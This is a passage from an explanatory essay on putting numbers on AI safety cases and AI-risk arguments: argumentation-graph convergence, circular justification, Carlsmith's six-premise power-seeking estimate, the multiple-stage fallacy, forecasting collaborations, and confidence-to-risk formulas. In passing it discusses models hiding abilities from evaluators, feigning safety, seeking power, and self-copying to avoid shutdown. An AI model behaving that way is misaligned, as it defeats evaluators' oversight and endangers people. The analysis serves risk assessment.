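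Suppose, under the constellations approach, that each argument is independently present with probability 0.9. The first argument is credulously acceptable whenever it is present, which has a probability of 90%. It is sceptically acceptable only when it is present and the second argument is absent, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.1, or 9%. The answer depends almost entirely on how to treat an unresolved dispute, and a developer who reported only DF-QuAD's 0.47 would hide this.

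### When do the scores settle?

Mossakowski and Neuhaus proved that scores converge when a change shrinks as it spreads through the graph. The test for rules that add up strengths multiplies the largest number of supporters and attackers that any argument has by the steepest rate at which a change in their total strength can alter its score. If the product is below 1, differences between successive rounds shrink and the scores converge. Under the Euler-based rule, the rate is always below a quarter, so the scores are certain to converge when no argument has more than four supporters and attackers in total.

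Potyka extended the result to DF-QuAD, which multiplies instead of adding. The table shows how many supporters and attackers an argument can have before the guarantee stops applying.

| Rule | Always settles if no argument has more than | Can fail if an argument has |
|---|---|---|
| Euler-based | 4 | 6 |
| Quadratic energy | 1 | 2 |
| DF-QuAD, base scores strictly between 0 and 1 | 1 | 2 |

These limits apply only to graphs with cycles. The failures come from a family of graphs with two groups of arguments, where each argument attacks itself and the rest of its group and supports every argument in the other group. Arguments that attack themselves are unusual, but a report that warns readers to distrust all such reports is close to one. In the smallest graph, one argument has a base score of 0.9 and the other 0.1. Potyka found that DF-QuAD and quadratic energy both end up alternating between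 two sets of scores. Under DF-QuAD with gradual updates, the scores settle at about 0.64 and 0.36.

Mossakowski and Neuhaus also proved that no rule that adds up strengths and satisfies their basic principles can settle on every graph. They found rules that always settle, but these count only the strongest supporter and the strongest attacker of each argument. Under these rules, a second strong objection has no effect unless it is stronger than the first.

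Potyka showed that a rule can guarantee convergence by reducing the influence of supporters and attackers, but that claims then stay close to their base scores. When the Euler-based rule counts only the strongest arguments on each side, for example, no claim can move more than 0.25 from its base score. Dividing the influence in DF-QuAD by a constant has a similar effect. To guarantee convergence on a graph where arguments have up to ten supporters and attackers, the constant must be about ten. Ten objections close to full strength could then lower a claim only from 0.9 to about 0.81. For a safety case, this may be worse than a calculation that visibly fails, because the developer gets a stable score that objections can barely change.

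Gradual updating doesn't have this drawback, and any scores it settles on also satisfy the original rule. Potyka reported in 2018 that nobody had found a graph on which it failed to settle, and that it could settle quickly on cyclic graphs with thousands of arguments. But there was no general proof that it always settles.

In 2026, Alfano and colleagues studied the same problem for their double-ReLU rule. On one small cyclic graph, one argument's strength alternates between 1 and 0.5 while another's alternates between 0 and 0.5. They proved that a smoothed version of the rule converges if users give supporters and attackers a low enough weight. For the version that divides by the total strength on both sides, a weight below 2/(3d) is low enough, where d is the largest number of supporters and attackers that any argument has. Potyka's trade-off applies here too, since at such weights no claim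 can move more than about a third from its base score.

Another of their theorems states that scores converge at any weight if every argument belongs to at most one cycle. This seems wrong. Two arguments that attack each other form a single cycle, but if both have a base score of 1 and the weight is 3, each new score is 1 minus 1.5 times the other's previous score, cut off at zero. The scores flip between 1 and 0, and smoothing makes almost no difference. Failures to converge were uncommon in their experiments. With a weight of 1, their rules converged on at least 95% of 3,000 test graphs containing between 100 and 3,000 arguments.

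*Strength Change Explanations in Quantitative Argumentation* (2026) allows an argument's final strength to be "undefined", because the procedure may not converge on a cyclic graph. Software for safety cases should also report "undefined" when the procedure doesn't converge, rather than the score from the last round.

Convergence shows only that the calculation settles on an answer. The two claims that rose from 0.5 to 1 without any evidence each have one supporter and a base score strictly between 0 and 1, so the theorem guarantees that DF-QuAD will converge on unjustified scores for them.

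### Can a circle justify anything?

*Fading Foundations* (Atkinson and Peijnenburg, 2017) traces the philosophical dispute about circular arguments to the ancient sceptics Agrippa and Sextus Empiricus. Someone who keeps asking for reasons will get an endless chain, an unsupported assumption or a circle. When two claims each depend on the other, Sextus recommended suspending judgement about both. Foundationalists reply that some beliefs need no support from other beliefs, while coherentists hold that beliefs can justify one another by fitting together.

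Atkinson and Peijnenburg argue that circles look different once support is a matter of probability. In an earlier paper, *Justification by Infinite Loops* (2010), they showed that a claim can have a well-defined probability even if its justification forms a closed loop. Take two claims, each 90% likely if the other is true and 20% likely if the other is false. If they have the same probability p, then:

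p = 0.9p + 0.2(1 − p)

This gives 0.3p = 0.2, so p is 2/3. Nobody has to supply a starting probability for either claim. An assessor who guesses 0 and applies the formula repeatedly gets 0.2, 0.34, 0.44 and so on, approaching 2/3. Starting from 1 gives values that fall toward the same answer.

According to *Loops and Networks* (2017), a chapter of their book, an infinite loop gives the same value as an infinite chain except in a special class of cases. In a chain where each claim has a probability of 0.9 if the next claim is true and 0.2 if it is false, the first claim's probability is 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.7² × 0.2 and so on, which also adds up to 2/3. The claim at the far end of a long chain has little influence, which is the "fading" in the book's title. After ten steps, changing that claim from certainly false to certainly true raises the first claim's probability by less than three percentage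 points.

The sum also shows where the 2/3 comes from. Every term contains the 0.2, the probability that a claim is true even if the claim meant to support it is false. That is support from outside the loop. If we keep the 90% and reduce the outside support, the answer falls:

| Probability of each claim if the other is false | Probability of both claims |
|---|---|
| 20% | 67% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 5% | 33% |
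| 0% | 0% |

Without outside support, both claims get a probability of zero, even if the link between them is strong. But if each claim guarantees the other, so that the conditional probabilities are 1 and 0, the equation becomes p = p and any probability satisfies it. An assessor therefore learns nothing from a circle of guarantees. This matters for Assurance 2.0 because it requires sub-claims to guarantee the claim above them.

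The conditional probabilities also need support. For the developer who argued that its model was too weak to hide abilities, the 20% might come from experience with other models, and an assessor would want to see that evidence. The probabilities must also be consistent with each other. Suppose the first claim is 90% likely if the second is true and 20% likely if it is false, while the second is 60% likely if the first is true and 50% likely if it is false. Solving the two equations gives 59% for the first claim and 56% for the second, which look reasonable. But the chance that both are true is 50% if we take 90% of 56%, and 35% if we take 60% of 59%, so no joint distribution fits all four conditional probabilities.

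Philosophers have made related objections to Atkinson and Peijnenburg's work on endless chains. *A Note Concerning Infinite Regresses of Deferred Justification* examines the grounds for the beliefs in Atkinson and Peijnenburg's examples and finds no reason to think that the regress justifies them. *Infinite epistemic regress and internalism* (2014) argues that they don't address the traditional regress problem, because they don't adopt all three of its assumptions. It also finds a problem with their notion of making something probable. *Coherentism* argues more broadly that the whole Bayesian study of coherentism is misplaced, because coherence is not itself a probabilistic notion.

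The mathematics still holds despite these objections. Atkinson and Peijnenburg have shown that a circle can be consistent and have a definite probability. But a safety case also needs reasons for the numbers that determine that probability, and the sceptic's demand for such reasons still seems fair.

The psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford defend some circular arguments on different grounds. In their 2007 Bayesian account, an argument of the form "P, therefore P" can't change anyone's confidence. But other arguments that people call circular use a hypothesis to interpret an observation. For instance, physicists take certain tracks in a cloud chamber as evidence of electrons because electrons leave such tracks. The observation could have turned out otherwise, so it can provide evidence. How much it provides depends on what the listener already believed.

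An AI evaluation can work the same way. Suppose a valid test always gives a low score to a model that lacks some ability and never to a model that has it. An invalid test gives a low score half the time, whether or not the model has the ability. A developer and a critic are both 70% confident that the test is valid. The developer is 80% confident that the model lacks the ability, and the critic is 20% confident. The model then scores low.

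| Assessor | Model lacks the ability | Test is valid |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | 80% → 96% | 70% → 79% |
| Critic | 20% → 59% | 70% → 48% |

The developer trusts the test more because it gave the expected result, and trusts the claim more because of the test. Both increases are legitimate because they come from a single calculation using one observation. But if the developer then uses the 79% as a reason to count the same score again, confidence in the claim rises to 99.5%, and the extra confidence is unjustified.

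The critic also becomes more confident that the model lacks the ability, but less confident in the test. So a developer can't persuade a critic that a test is valid just by pointing out that the results were as expected. The developer needs a check that both would accept, such as the test's record on models whose abilities are known.

### Ways to repair a circle

The simplest fix is to forbid cycles, as Bayesian networks do by definition. This avoids the problems that cycles cause in the calculation, but somebody has to decide which link to remove, and the choice affects the scores. If two claims support each other and each starts at 0.5, DF-QuAD gives 0.75 to the claim that keeps its supporter and 0.5 to the other. A ban also gives developers a reason to move the circle out of the diagram and into the design of a test, where it is harder to find.

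Merging the claims into one joint node preserves the connection between them. The assessor assigns a probability to each combination of true and false claims, and the group then serves as a single item in the rest of the network. For Atkinson and Peijnenburg's loop, the probabilities are 60% that both claims are true, 6.7% that only the first is, 6.7% that only the second is and 26.7% that neither is. *Probabilistic Deduction* solves a loop in a similar way. Claim A has a probability of 70% given claim B, and B has a probability of 60% given A. These two numbers don't determine the probability of A, but adding an outside probability of 50% for B fixes it at 58%.

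Inconsistent estimates can't go unnoticed in a joint node, because a single set of probabilities has to account for all of them. But joint nodes become impractical for large circles, because the number of separate probabilities needed grows from three for two claims to 1,023 for ten.

Some circular arguments describe a sequence of events, and the assessor can remove the circularity by dating the claims. Suppose a developer sees few incidents in March, concludes that misuse is rare and cuts its monitoring budget. In April it sees even fewer incidents and becomes more confident. If the safety case contains a single claim that misuse is rare, that claim seems to justify the budget cut and also to gain support from the low count that the cut produced. With separate claims for March and April, a reader can see that the April count is weaker evidence because the developer was monitoring less carefully.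 Dating the claims doesn't help if nothing new happens between the dates, because each month's claim then repeats the same reasoning without new evidence.

The last repair is to require outside evidence and stop each claim from receiving its own support back. *CP-logic* shows how to build this into a Bayesian network by adding one extra node for each claim in the loop and making every claim depend on all the extra nodes. If these nodes record whether each claim has outside support, the two claims at 0.5 each get 75% instead of 100%. This method also becomes unwieldy as the loop grows, but an assessor can make a rough check without it by deleting the links inside the loop and seeing what support remains.

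Demanding outside evidence seems the best default for a safety case, because the developer has the burden of proof and this repair also works on circles that the diagram doesn't show. In the example of the model that was supposedly too weak to hide its abilities, deleting the two links leaves no support. The developer could break the circle by training a copy of the model to hide a known ability and checking whether its evaluators can draw that ability out. If they can, that would support the claim about elicitation without assuming that the original model is too weak to hide anything, although an ability that a model hid without being trained to might be harder to find.

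## What have graded models of the AI-risk debate found?

A safety case covers one system in a stated use. Researchers have applied similar methods to the wider question of whether advanced AI will cause a global catastrophe. The premises there are forecasts about the coming decades, so the probabilities rest mostly on judgement, and how someone divides up the question can matter as much as the evidence.

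### Six premises and a 5% product

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021), then at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on AI risk, broke the question into six premises and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones were true. His argument concerns what he calls APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware). These systems outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and they understand what they could gain from having power over people.

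| Premise, by 2070 | Probability given the earlier premises | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
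| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

An existential catastrophe here is an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures humanity could realistically reach.

Carlsmith is most doubtful about the third and fifth premises. On the third, he expects ordinary testing to reveal many problems before deployment, unless a system successfully pretends to be safer than it is. On the fifth, he points out that $1 trillion of damage is about six times the damage from Hurricane Katrina, which is far short of humanity permanently losing control. Raising his estimates for these two premises could also increase the product the most. Doubling either would double the product, whereas complete certainty about the sixth would raise it only from 5.1% to 5.4%.

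Carlsmith calls the figures unstable and says his central estimate moves between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood. Low estimates for every premise gave him about 1%, and high estimates gave about 40%. The product of the premises' probabilities is also a minimum, because a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false. For instance, someone might build APS systems out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases.

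In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate from 5% to more than 10%. If he changed only the probability that APS systems will be feasible, raising it to 100%, the product of the premises' probabilities would be just 7.9%. The new estimate therefore also implies more risk in the later premises or in scenarios outside the argument.

A single number may give the wrong impression when the range is as wide as 1% to 40%. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, recommends reporting belief and plausibility, the two measures from Dempster–Shafer theory. Carlsmith's 1% and 40% aren't those measures, since each comes from choosing extreme estimates for all six premises at once, but reporting both still shows readers how little the evidence settles.

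### Does adding stages lower the answer?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, objects to estimating an outcome's probability by listing the stages leading to it, giving each a moderate probability, and multiplying them to get a small number. He named this the multiple-stage fallacy. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* gives the example of forecaster Nate Silver's list of six stages that Donald Trump had to survive to win the 2016 Republican nomination. Silver gave the last two stages 50% each, so after Trump had passed the first four, his chance should have been 25%. Prediction markets put it at 74% by then, as Yudkowsky notes in a passage that *The multiple stage fallacy* reproduces. He thinks Silver probably judged the later stages by what he already believed about Trump, when he should have asked what he would believe after seeing Trump pass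 the first four.

The reply is that, by the chain rule, multiplying gives the exact answer for any number of stages, provided each probability takes full account of the stages before it. Suppose there are six stages, and that we are equally likely to be in a world where each has a 90% chance of happening or one where each has a 10% chance. Before anything happens, every stage has a 50% chance, and multiplying six of those gives 1.6%. But once the first stage has happened, we are probably in the favourable world, so the second has an 82% chance, the third 89% and the rest about 90%. The correct product is 27%, which is 17 times as high. A shared premise causes the same error when a claim needs several arguments to hold and we multiply their probabilities as if they were independent.

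Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute applied the objection to Carlsmith's report in his *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He argued that if an author tries to sound reasonably uncertain about every stage, the answer tends towards 1 in 2ⁿ for n stages. That is about 1.6% for six stages and 12.5% for three, and Carlsmith's 5% falls between them. Soares also thought that Carlsmith had treated the two outcomes unequally, because catastrophe required six conditions to hold while survival required only one of them to fail. He sketched a reverse argument in which humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem is fairly easy and researchers take it seriously. Probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% for these conditions would give a 22.5% chance of survival.

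Carlsmith answered that some conclusions do need many things to go a certain way. For example, a prediction that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats you deserves a very low probability, and splitting it up shows why. He thought the skill was in dividing an argument where its real uncertainties lie. He also doubted that survival needs all three of Soares's conditions, since a mediocre research community might still solve an easy problem. He didn't think the catastrophes that his premises miss accounted for anything close to half of the total risk. If he is right, his 5% product would imply a total below about 10%.

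Correlation between the premises is harder to settle. Soares suggested that a world that has already gone through the first few stages probably contains some underlying force that makes the later ones likely too. Carlsmith accepted the general point but couldn't see why the difficulty of making AI safe would be linked to when AI arrives or how well governments respond. The best link he could find was that if the early stages happened as Yudkowsky expects, that would be a reason to trust Yudkowsky about the later ones.

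There is little evidence on how well people condition on earlier premises in practice, but Soares tested himself. He had estimated a 77% chance of catastrophe using a three-premise version of the argument from Carlsmith's appendix, and he guessed that the six-premise version would give him a lower figure. His quick estimates for the six premises multiplied to 69%, so adding three premises lowered his figure by eight percentage points even though he had anticipated the effect.

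Carlsmith's own estimate changed less with the number of premises, at about 5% with either six or three. The geometric mean of his six probabilities is about 61%, and three premises at that level would multiply to 23%, so he evidently didn't just give every premise a middling number. This is a weak test, though, because he already had the six-premise result and was trying to keep his answers consistent. The Trump example is also weak, since it is a single case that Yudkowsky picked because the forecast was failing. A proper test would give some forecasters a long list of stages and others a short one, for many events whose outcomes later become known.

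### Putting the disputed questions in one graph

Carlsmith told Soares that he wanted to try versions of the argument built around factors that affect several premises together, such as how suddenly AI capabilities improve. The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project (MTAIR) took roughly that approach. In 2019, Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah had drawn a diagram of the main disputed hypotheses in AI safety, with arrows showing which bear on which others. The MTAIR team turned this into a larger software model and published a summary report in 2022. One part of the model covers analogies and general beliefs about intelligence, which feed into parts on the routes to high-level machine intelligence and the speed of progress afterwards. Other parts cover whether trained systems will develop goals of their own, whether safety research can help, and how humans might lose control.

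A graph like this can represent a cause that several premises share. In the following example with invented figures, AI progress is equally likely to be sudden or gradual. If it is sudden, Carlsmith's fourth premise has a 90% chance and his fifth, given the fourth, has 70%, because people get few warnings and little time to correct mistakes. If it is gradual, the chances are 40% and 10%. Averaging each premise separately gives 65% and 40%, the same as Carlsmith's numbers, and a product of 26%. Working through the two cases separately gives 63% for sudden progress and 4% for gradual progress, which average to 33.5%. If the assessor then decides that sudden progress has an 80% chance, the figure rises to 51%. A participant who disputes the result can see that the argument is really about the speed of progress. (None of this shows that Carlsmith's 40% is wrong, since he meant it to be conditional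 already.)

MTAIR's software could accept probabilities, but the project left most of the disputed inputs for experts to estimate later, and the summary report doesn't give an overall probability of catastrophe. The team therefore mapped which questions depend on which, but didn't measure how strongly. Filling in the numbers would be laborious because a yes-or-no question that depends on four others needs 16 conditional probabilities, and few experts have an opinion about every combination.

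### Twenty-two people look for what would change their minds

Another approach lets participants structure the argument themselves and asks which future events would change their views. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this in April and May 2023, after a 2022 tournament found that AI experts and superforecasters disagreed widely about the risk and hardly persuaded each other. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the follow-up, an adversarial collaboration in which opponents work together to find the source of their disagreement.

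Two groups of eleven people spent eight weeks considering whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The sceptical group had nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The concerned group was made up entirely of domain experts recommended by Open Philanthropy staff and people in the effective altruism movement. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

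| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

The sceptics' arguments may have had little to do with the fall in the concerned group's estimates, although the fall looks like movement towards the sceptics' view. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because politicians and the public had begun paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

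These percentages and Carlsmith's measure different things. The institute counted only human extinction, or a collapse that leaves fewer than a million people alive or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for a million years. A future in which AI systems hold all the power and billions of people live on would not count under that definition, but it very probably would in Carlsmith's argument.

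Participants then looked for cruxes, questions that would mostly resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates. One of the strongest was whether METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Such a finding would worry the sceptics, who generally distrusted theoretical arguments but said they would respond to a demonstration. The concerned group would be reassured if no such finding emerged, because years of progress would have passed without the ability appearing.

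Apart from that question, the two groups mostly wanted different evidence. The concerned group's top cruxes were about alignment, or whether researchers can make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. The sceptics' top cruxes were about lethal technologies and AI systems seeking power in harmful ways. Near-term economic effects and many measures of AI capability, though common topics of public debate, were weak cruxes for both groups.

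Rosenberg and colleagues calculated how much learning the answer to the METR question would narrow the gap for a typical pair with one member from each group. On average, the gap would fall from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

An average can hide large movements in one person's estimate. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate how informative the better questions were with a concerned participant who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% and finds a question with a 20% chance of resolving "yes". If it does, their estimate drops nearly 19 points to 6.2%, and otherwise it rises to 29.7%. Even so, the question is only about 5% to 10% as informative as an oracle that reveals whether the catastrophe will happen.

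The average gap is also hard to shrink because nobody can expect the answer to a question to move their own estimate in a particular direction on average. If two people agree on how likely each answer is, learning the answer therefore can't shrink the average gap between them. A question brings them closer on average only if they also disagree about its answer, so that at least one of them will probably be surprised.

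The forecasts beyond 2030 revealed more about the disagreement. Both groups thought it very likely that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields (median 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned). Their dispute is therefore mostly about Carlsmith's later premises. They disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be for an advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. They also disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, with a median answer of 2045 among the concerned and 2450 among the sceptics.

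The groups nearly agreed in their forecasts for the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a median probability of 30%, and the concerned group 40%, to a broader set of bad outcomes that included extinction, the loss of half the population and very low wellbeing. Much of the gap between their forecasts for 2100 is therefore about timing and what counts as a catastrophe. The sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the example of humans driving many large mammals extinct on most continents.

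### Modelling one kind of harm at a time

In December 2025, Murray and colleagues proposed a method for narrower questions and much shorter horizons. They say their models follow events in the order they would happen, while a safety case follows the logic of an argument. For each attack scenario, the analyst estimates the yearly harm without AI and then how AI would change it. The analyst could then use the output as evidence for a claim in a safety case.

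Expected annual harm is the product of the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. Suppose ten groups each attempt 20 attacks a year. An attack needs three steps, which succeed 50%, 40% and 50% of the time, so one attempt in ten succeeds. If each success does $2 million of damage, the expected harm is $40 million a year. If an AI model lets each group make 30 attempts and raises the second step's success rate to 60%, the expected harm rises to $90 million. Each step's success rate has to be conditional on success at the earlier steps, because an attacker who has got past the first step is probably more skilled than average.

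Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method has some of the same difficulty reaching high confidence as safety cases, but they think that using ranges and Monte Carlo simulation overcomes it. Whether it does depends on how the simulation treats correlations between factors. Suppose each of the four factors is equally likely to be half or double its central value. If the simulation draws them independently, the chance that all four come out high, for 16 times the central harm, is about 6%. If they all rise and fall together with the capability of the next model, the chance is 50%. Carlsmith also sampled from ranges for his premises, and noted that the sampling missed some kinds of correlation. These correlations could determine whether a claim such as "a 5% chance of more than $500 million in damage" is true.

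Barrett and colleagues give the method its fullest trial in a companion paper on cyberattacks. Murray and colleagues hope the method will extend to biological weapons, manipulation and loss of control, but they exclude gradual harms such as disruption of the labour market.

### Changed minds and checked forecasts

*Why They Disagree* (2025) doesn't assign probabilities, but its findings about where people disagree are similar to the Forecasting Research Institute's. It sorts the premises in debates about AI risk into types and compares those on which people diverge with all the premises they use. In 7,477 paired comparisons on existential risk, claims about cause and effect made up 37% of the divergences but only 29% of all premises, while forecasts made up 25% of the divergences and 11% of the premises. Factual claims made up 19% of the divergences and 39% of the premises. Two people who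 accept the same test results can therefore still disagree about what those results will lead to, which may be why so many capability measures made poor cruxes.

Few participants seem to have changed their minds because of a graded model. The sceptics' median estimate moved by two hundredths of a percentage point after 80 hours of work, although follow-up surveys found that each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Rosenberg and colleagues report that one highly informative crux for each group was whether its own peers would change their views by 2030. They think people would mostly treat such a change as a sign of new evidence, but people may also want to agree with their friends. Carlsmith has a related worry about his own views, because most of the people he discusses AI risk with are already concerned about it.

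Adversarial collaborations on other subjects have a somewhat better record. According to *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in one said it led to updated beliefs, 24% said it didn't, and 41% said it was complicated. Those scholars were usually running experiments together, so they had new data to respond to, while the AI forecasters had mainly each other's arguments.

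Nobody can yet score the main forecasts, because Carlsmith's runs to 2070 and the institute's to 2100. Some shorter-term forecasts from the 2022 tournament can now be scored. You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a secondary account, reports that a follow-up in September 2025 found that experts and superforecasters had badly underestimated near-term progress in AI. The superforecasters had given a probability of only 9.7% to benchmark results that then happened. This is a reason to trust their timelines less, but a weaker reason to doubt their low estimates of catastrophe, because the sceptics in the later collaboration already expected very capable AI by 2100 and based their doubts on what would happen after that.

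Scenario models should be easier to check once there is more data on harm linked to AI. As Murray and colleagues point out, if a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and yearly losses stay flat, a reviewer can see that something is wrong with the model. If losses rose as predicted, the result would be harder to interpret, because losses can rise for reasons unrelated to AI. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (September 2026), a paper from a workshop on the technical foundations of these models, still listed how to validate and update the models among its unresolved questions.

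## Can a deployment decision rest on the resulting number?

A safety case might justify 95% confidence that a model is acceptably safe, but whoever decides whether to release it also needs to know how much harm to expect. The same 95% confidence can be justified for two models even though one is a hundred times more dangerous than the other.

### From confidence to risk

Bloomfield and Rushby connect confidence to risk with a formula:

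R = P(ok) × R(ok) + P(not ok) × R(not ok)

P(ok) is confidence that the argument is correct, and R(ok) is the system's risk if the argument is correct. P(not ok) is the remaining doubt, and R(not ok) is the risk an assessor would expect without the argument.

Suppose we are 95% confident in a safety case's argument, and the risk of a catastrophe is one in a million if the argument is correct and one in a hundred if it isn't. The total risk is then about 0.05 × 0.01, or one in 2,000. As in the earlier example of a one-in-ten-million claim, nearly all the risk comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong.

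Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) pointed out in *Probing the Improbable* that when experts calculate the probability of a disaster, they are giving its probability assuming the argument behind the calculation is watertight. They concluded that the risks from the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN, were larger than the official estimates. The risks could still be small, but the official estimates alone can't establish that.

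The formula also shows which improvements would help most:

| Change | Total risk |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 2,000 |
| R(ok) falls to one in a billion | 1 in 2,000 |
| Confidence rises to 99% | 1 in 9,900 |
| R(not ok) falls to one in a thousand | 1 in 19,600 |

A developer in this position gains nothing by arguing for a tighter bound. It would do better to limit the damage if the argument is wrong, for example by releasing the model to a few users first and making it easy to withdraw.

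R(not ok) is also the hardest of these figures to estimate. An argument can fail because the evaluators prompted the model badly, in which case the model may still be harmless, or because the model was hiding a dangerous ability. If confidence in the argument stays at 95% but assessors' estimates of R(not ok) range from one in a thousand to one in ten, the total risk ranges from about one in 20,000 to one in 200.

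A decision can sometimes rest on a rough figure anyway. Barrett and colleagues assume that an executive lists the options, puts a value on each outcome, estimates the probabilities and picks the option with the highest expected benefit. Suppose a release would bring $2 billion in benefits and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. The release breaks even at a risk of one in 500, which corresponds to 80% confidence in the original example. Assessors who disagree about whether confidence is 90% or 97% would then still recommend the same decision. If the benefits were only $500 million, the release would break even at 95% confidence, and the same disagreement would matter a great deal. (This treats gains and losses as if they fell on the same people, but a developer may collect most of the gains while the public bears most of the losses.)

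Stricter risk limits require more precise figures. To bring the total risk below one in 100,000 without changing the other numbers, the assessor would need 99.91% confidence in the argument. The seven-part cyber fragment needed 99.3% confidence in every part just to reach 95% overall.

### Testing the methods with extreme cases

Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, asked whether anyone should trust such figures. Their review for NASA, also published as a journal article in 2017, covers twelve techniques. Five use Bayesian networks, six use Dempster–Shafer theory or related methods, and one uses weighted averages.

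They first tried to reproduce each technique's published example, and succeeded for ten of the twelve. They then looked for a case where each technique gave an implausible answer. Where possible, they altered the designers' own examples and kept the same rules and weights, so that nobody could accuse them of misusing the technique. They found counterexamples to nine. Bloomfield and Rushby write that the review found implausible results for all the methods, but the review lists no counterexample for the other three.

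In one group of counterexamples, a claim rests on 20 sub-claims, of which 19 deserve high confidence and one deserves very little. If the sub-claims are rated at 99% and 5% respectively, averaging gives the claim they support 94%. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that the logical check would already have ruled out the weak sub-claim. But assessors might well accept a sub-claim at 85%, and the average would then be 98%, although the probability that all 20 are true can't exceed 85%. Bloomfield and Rushby say the calculation helps to identify such weakly supported sub-claims, but an assessor would find this one by reading the individual figures, since the average hides it.

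Another counterexample shows that an average can depend on how the developer divides up a claim. Two sub-claims at 95% and 50% confidence average 72.5%. If the developer replaces the stronger one with ten smaller sub-claims, each at 95%, the average rises to 90.9%. Bloomfield and Rushby call this contrived, because an argument usually divides in a natural way and dividing it differently would change the confidences. They point out that each tenth of a test campaign deserves less confidence than the whole.

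Dividing a claim, unlike dividing evidence, should raise confidence in each part, because a claim about one hazard is easier to support than a claim about ten. If the ten are independent and there is 95% confidence that all of them are true, each deserves 99.5%, and the average rises to 95%. A better method, already in Bloomfield and Rushby's formula, is to weight each sub-claim by its share of the total concern. If the ten sub-claims together keep the half share of the claim they replaced, the result is about 75%, close to the original. The developer should therefore fix the weights before dividing the claim.

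In the third counterexample, a system is safe if its developer has dealt with every hazard on a list, and a side-claim states that the list is complete. Under a method based on Bayesian networks, cutting confidence in that side-claim from 99.9% to 0.01% lowers confidence in the system's safety only from 90.0% to 86.4%. Graydon and Holloway rightly find this implausible. Bloomfield and Rushby instead multiply by confidence in the side-claim, so their figure falls from 89.9% to 0.009%.

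Multiplication is an improvement, but 0.009% is too low, for the same reason as in the earlier software example. A system can be safe even if its hazard list has gaps, because the missing hazards might never arise. If an assessor thought there was a 50% chance of safety with an incomplete list, the overall probability of safety would be about 50%. Hardly anyone would claim a complete list of hazards for frontier AI, so the probability of safety with an incomplete list matters more there than the probability with a complete one.

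Graydon and Holloway's main objection, which doesn't depend on the counterexamples, is that only two of the twelve techniques came with any empirical assessment. Designers usually offered a worked example with a plausible answer, which doesn't show that the technique will give good answers elsewhere. Graydon and Holloway wanted controlled experiments or historical studies before anyone used such a technique to help decide whether to put a critical system into service. Bloomfield and Rushby's replies consist of more worked examples, so they don't answer this objection. As a fairly simple first experiment, researchers could plant flaws in some safety cases, give the cases to assessors who don't know which ones are flawed, and check whether the flawed ones receive lower scores.

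### The cost of producing the numbers

Graydon and Holloway also found no evidence about whether people could apply these techniques to arguments of realistic size. Diemert and Weber (2026) made the first estimate in *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*. They modelled an argument with about 350 claims and pieces of evidence, close to the average for six published cases, and counted the decisions an assessor would have to make. Their typical scenario assumes that software can supply sensible defaults for four steps out of five.

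| Method | Decisions, typical | Hours, typical | Decisions, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certus | 390 | 13 | 10,141 |
| Bayesian network | 480 | 14 | 971 |
| Dempster–Shafer | 735 | 26 | 1,716 |

The hours are rough estimates because Diemert and Weber chose the time for each decision by intuition. They allow five minutes for each decision about evidence and 30 seconds for each decision about how a step combines its parts. At those rates, 11 of the 13 hours for Certus go into rating 132 pieces of evidence. The Dempster–Shafer method takes longest mainly because it requires two five-minute ratings for each piece. If an assessor could give both ratings in five minutes, the total would be about 15 hours, so the study gives little reason to prefer one method to another. Diemert and Weber also designed Certus, and Diemert works for a company that sells software for managing assurance cases.

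Five minutes looks far too short to assess the evidence in an AI safety case. The external review of Google DeepMind's scheming case took about four person-months, and the reviewers still declined to publish point estimates. But most of that work went into deciding what the tests showed, which an assessor must do even without a calculation. In Diemert and Weber's model, the other decisions take only two to four hours.

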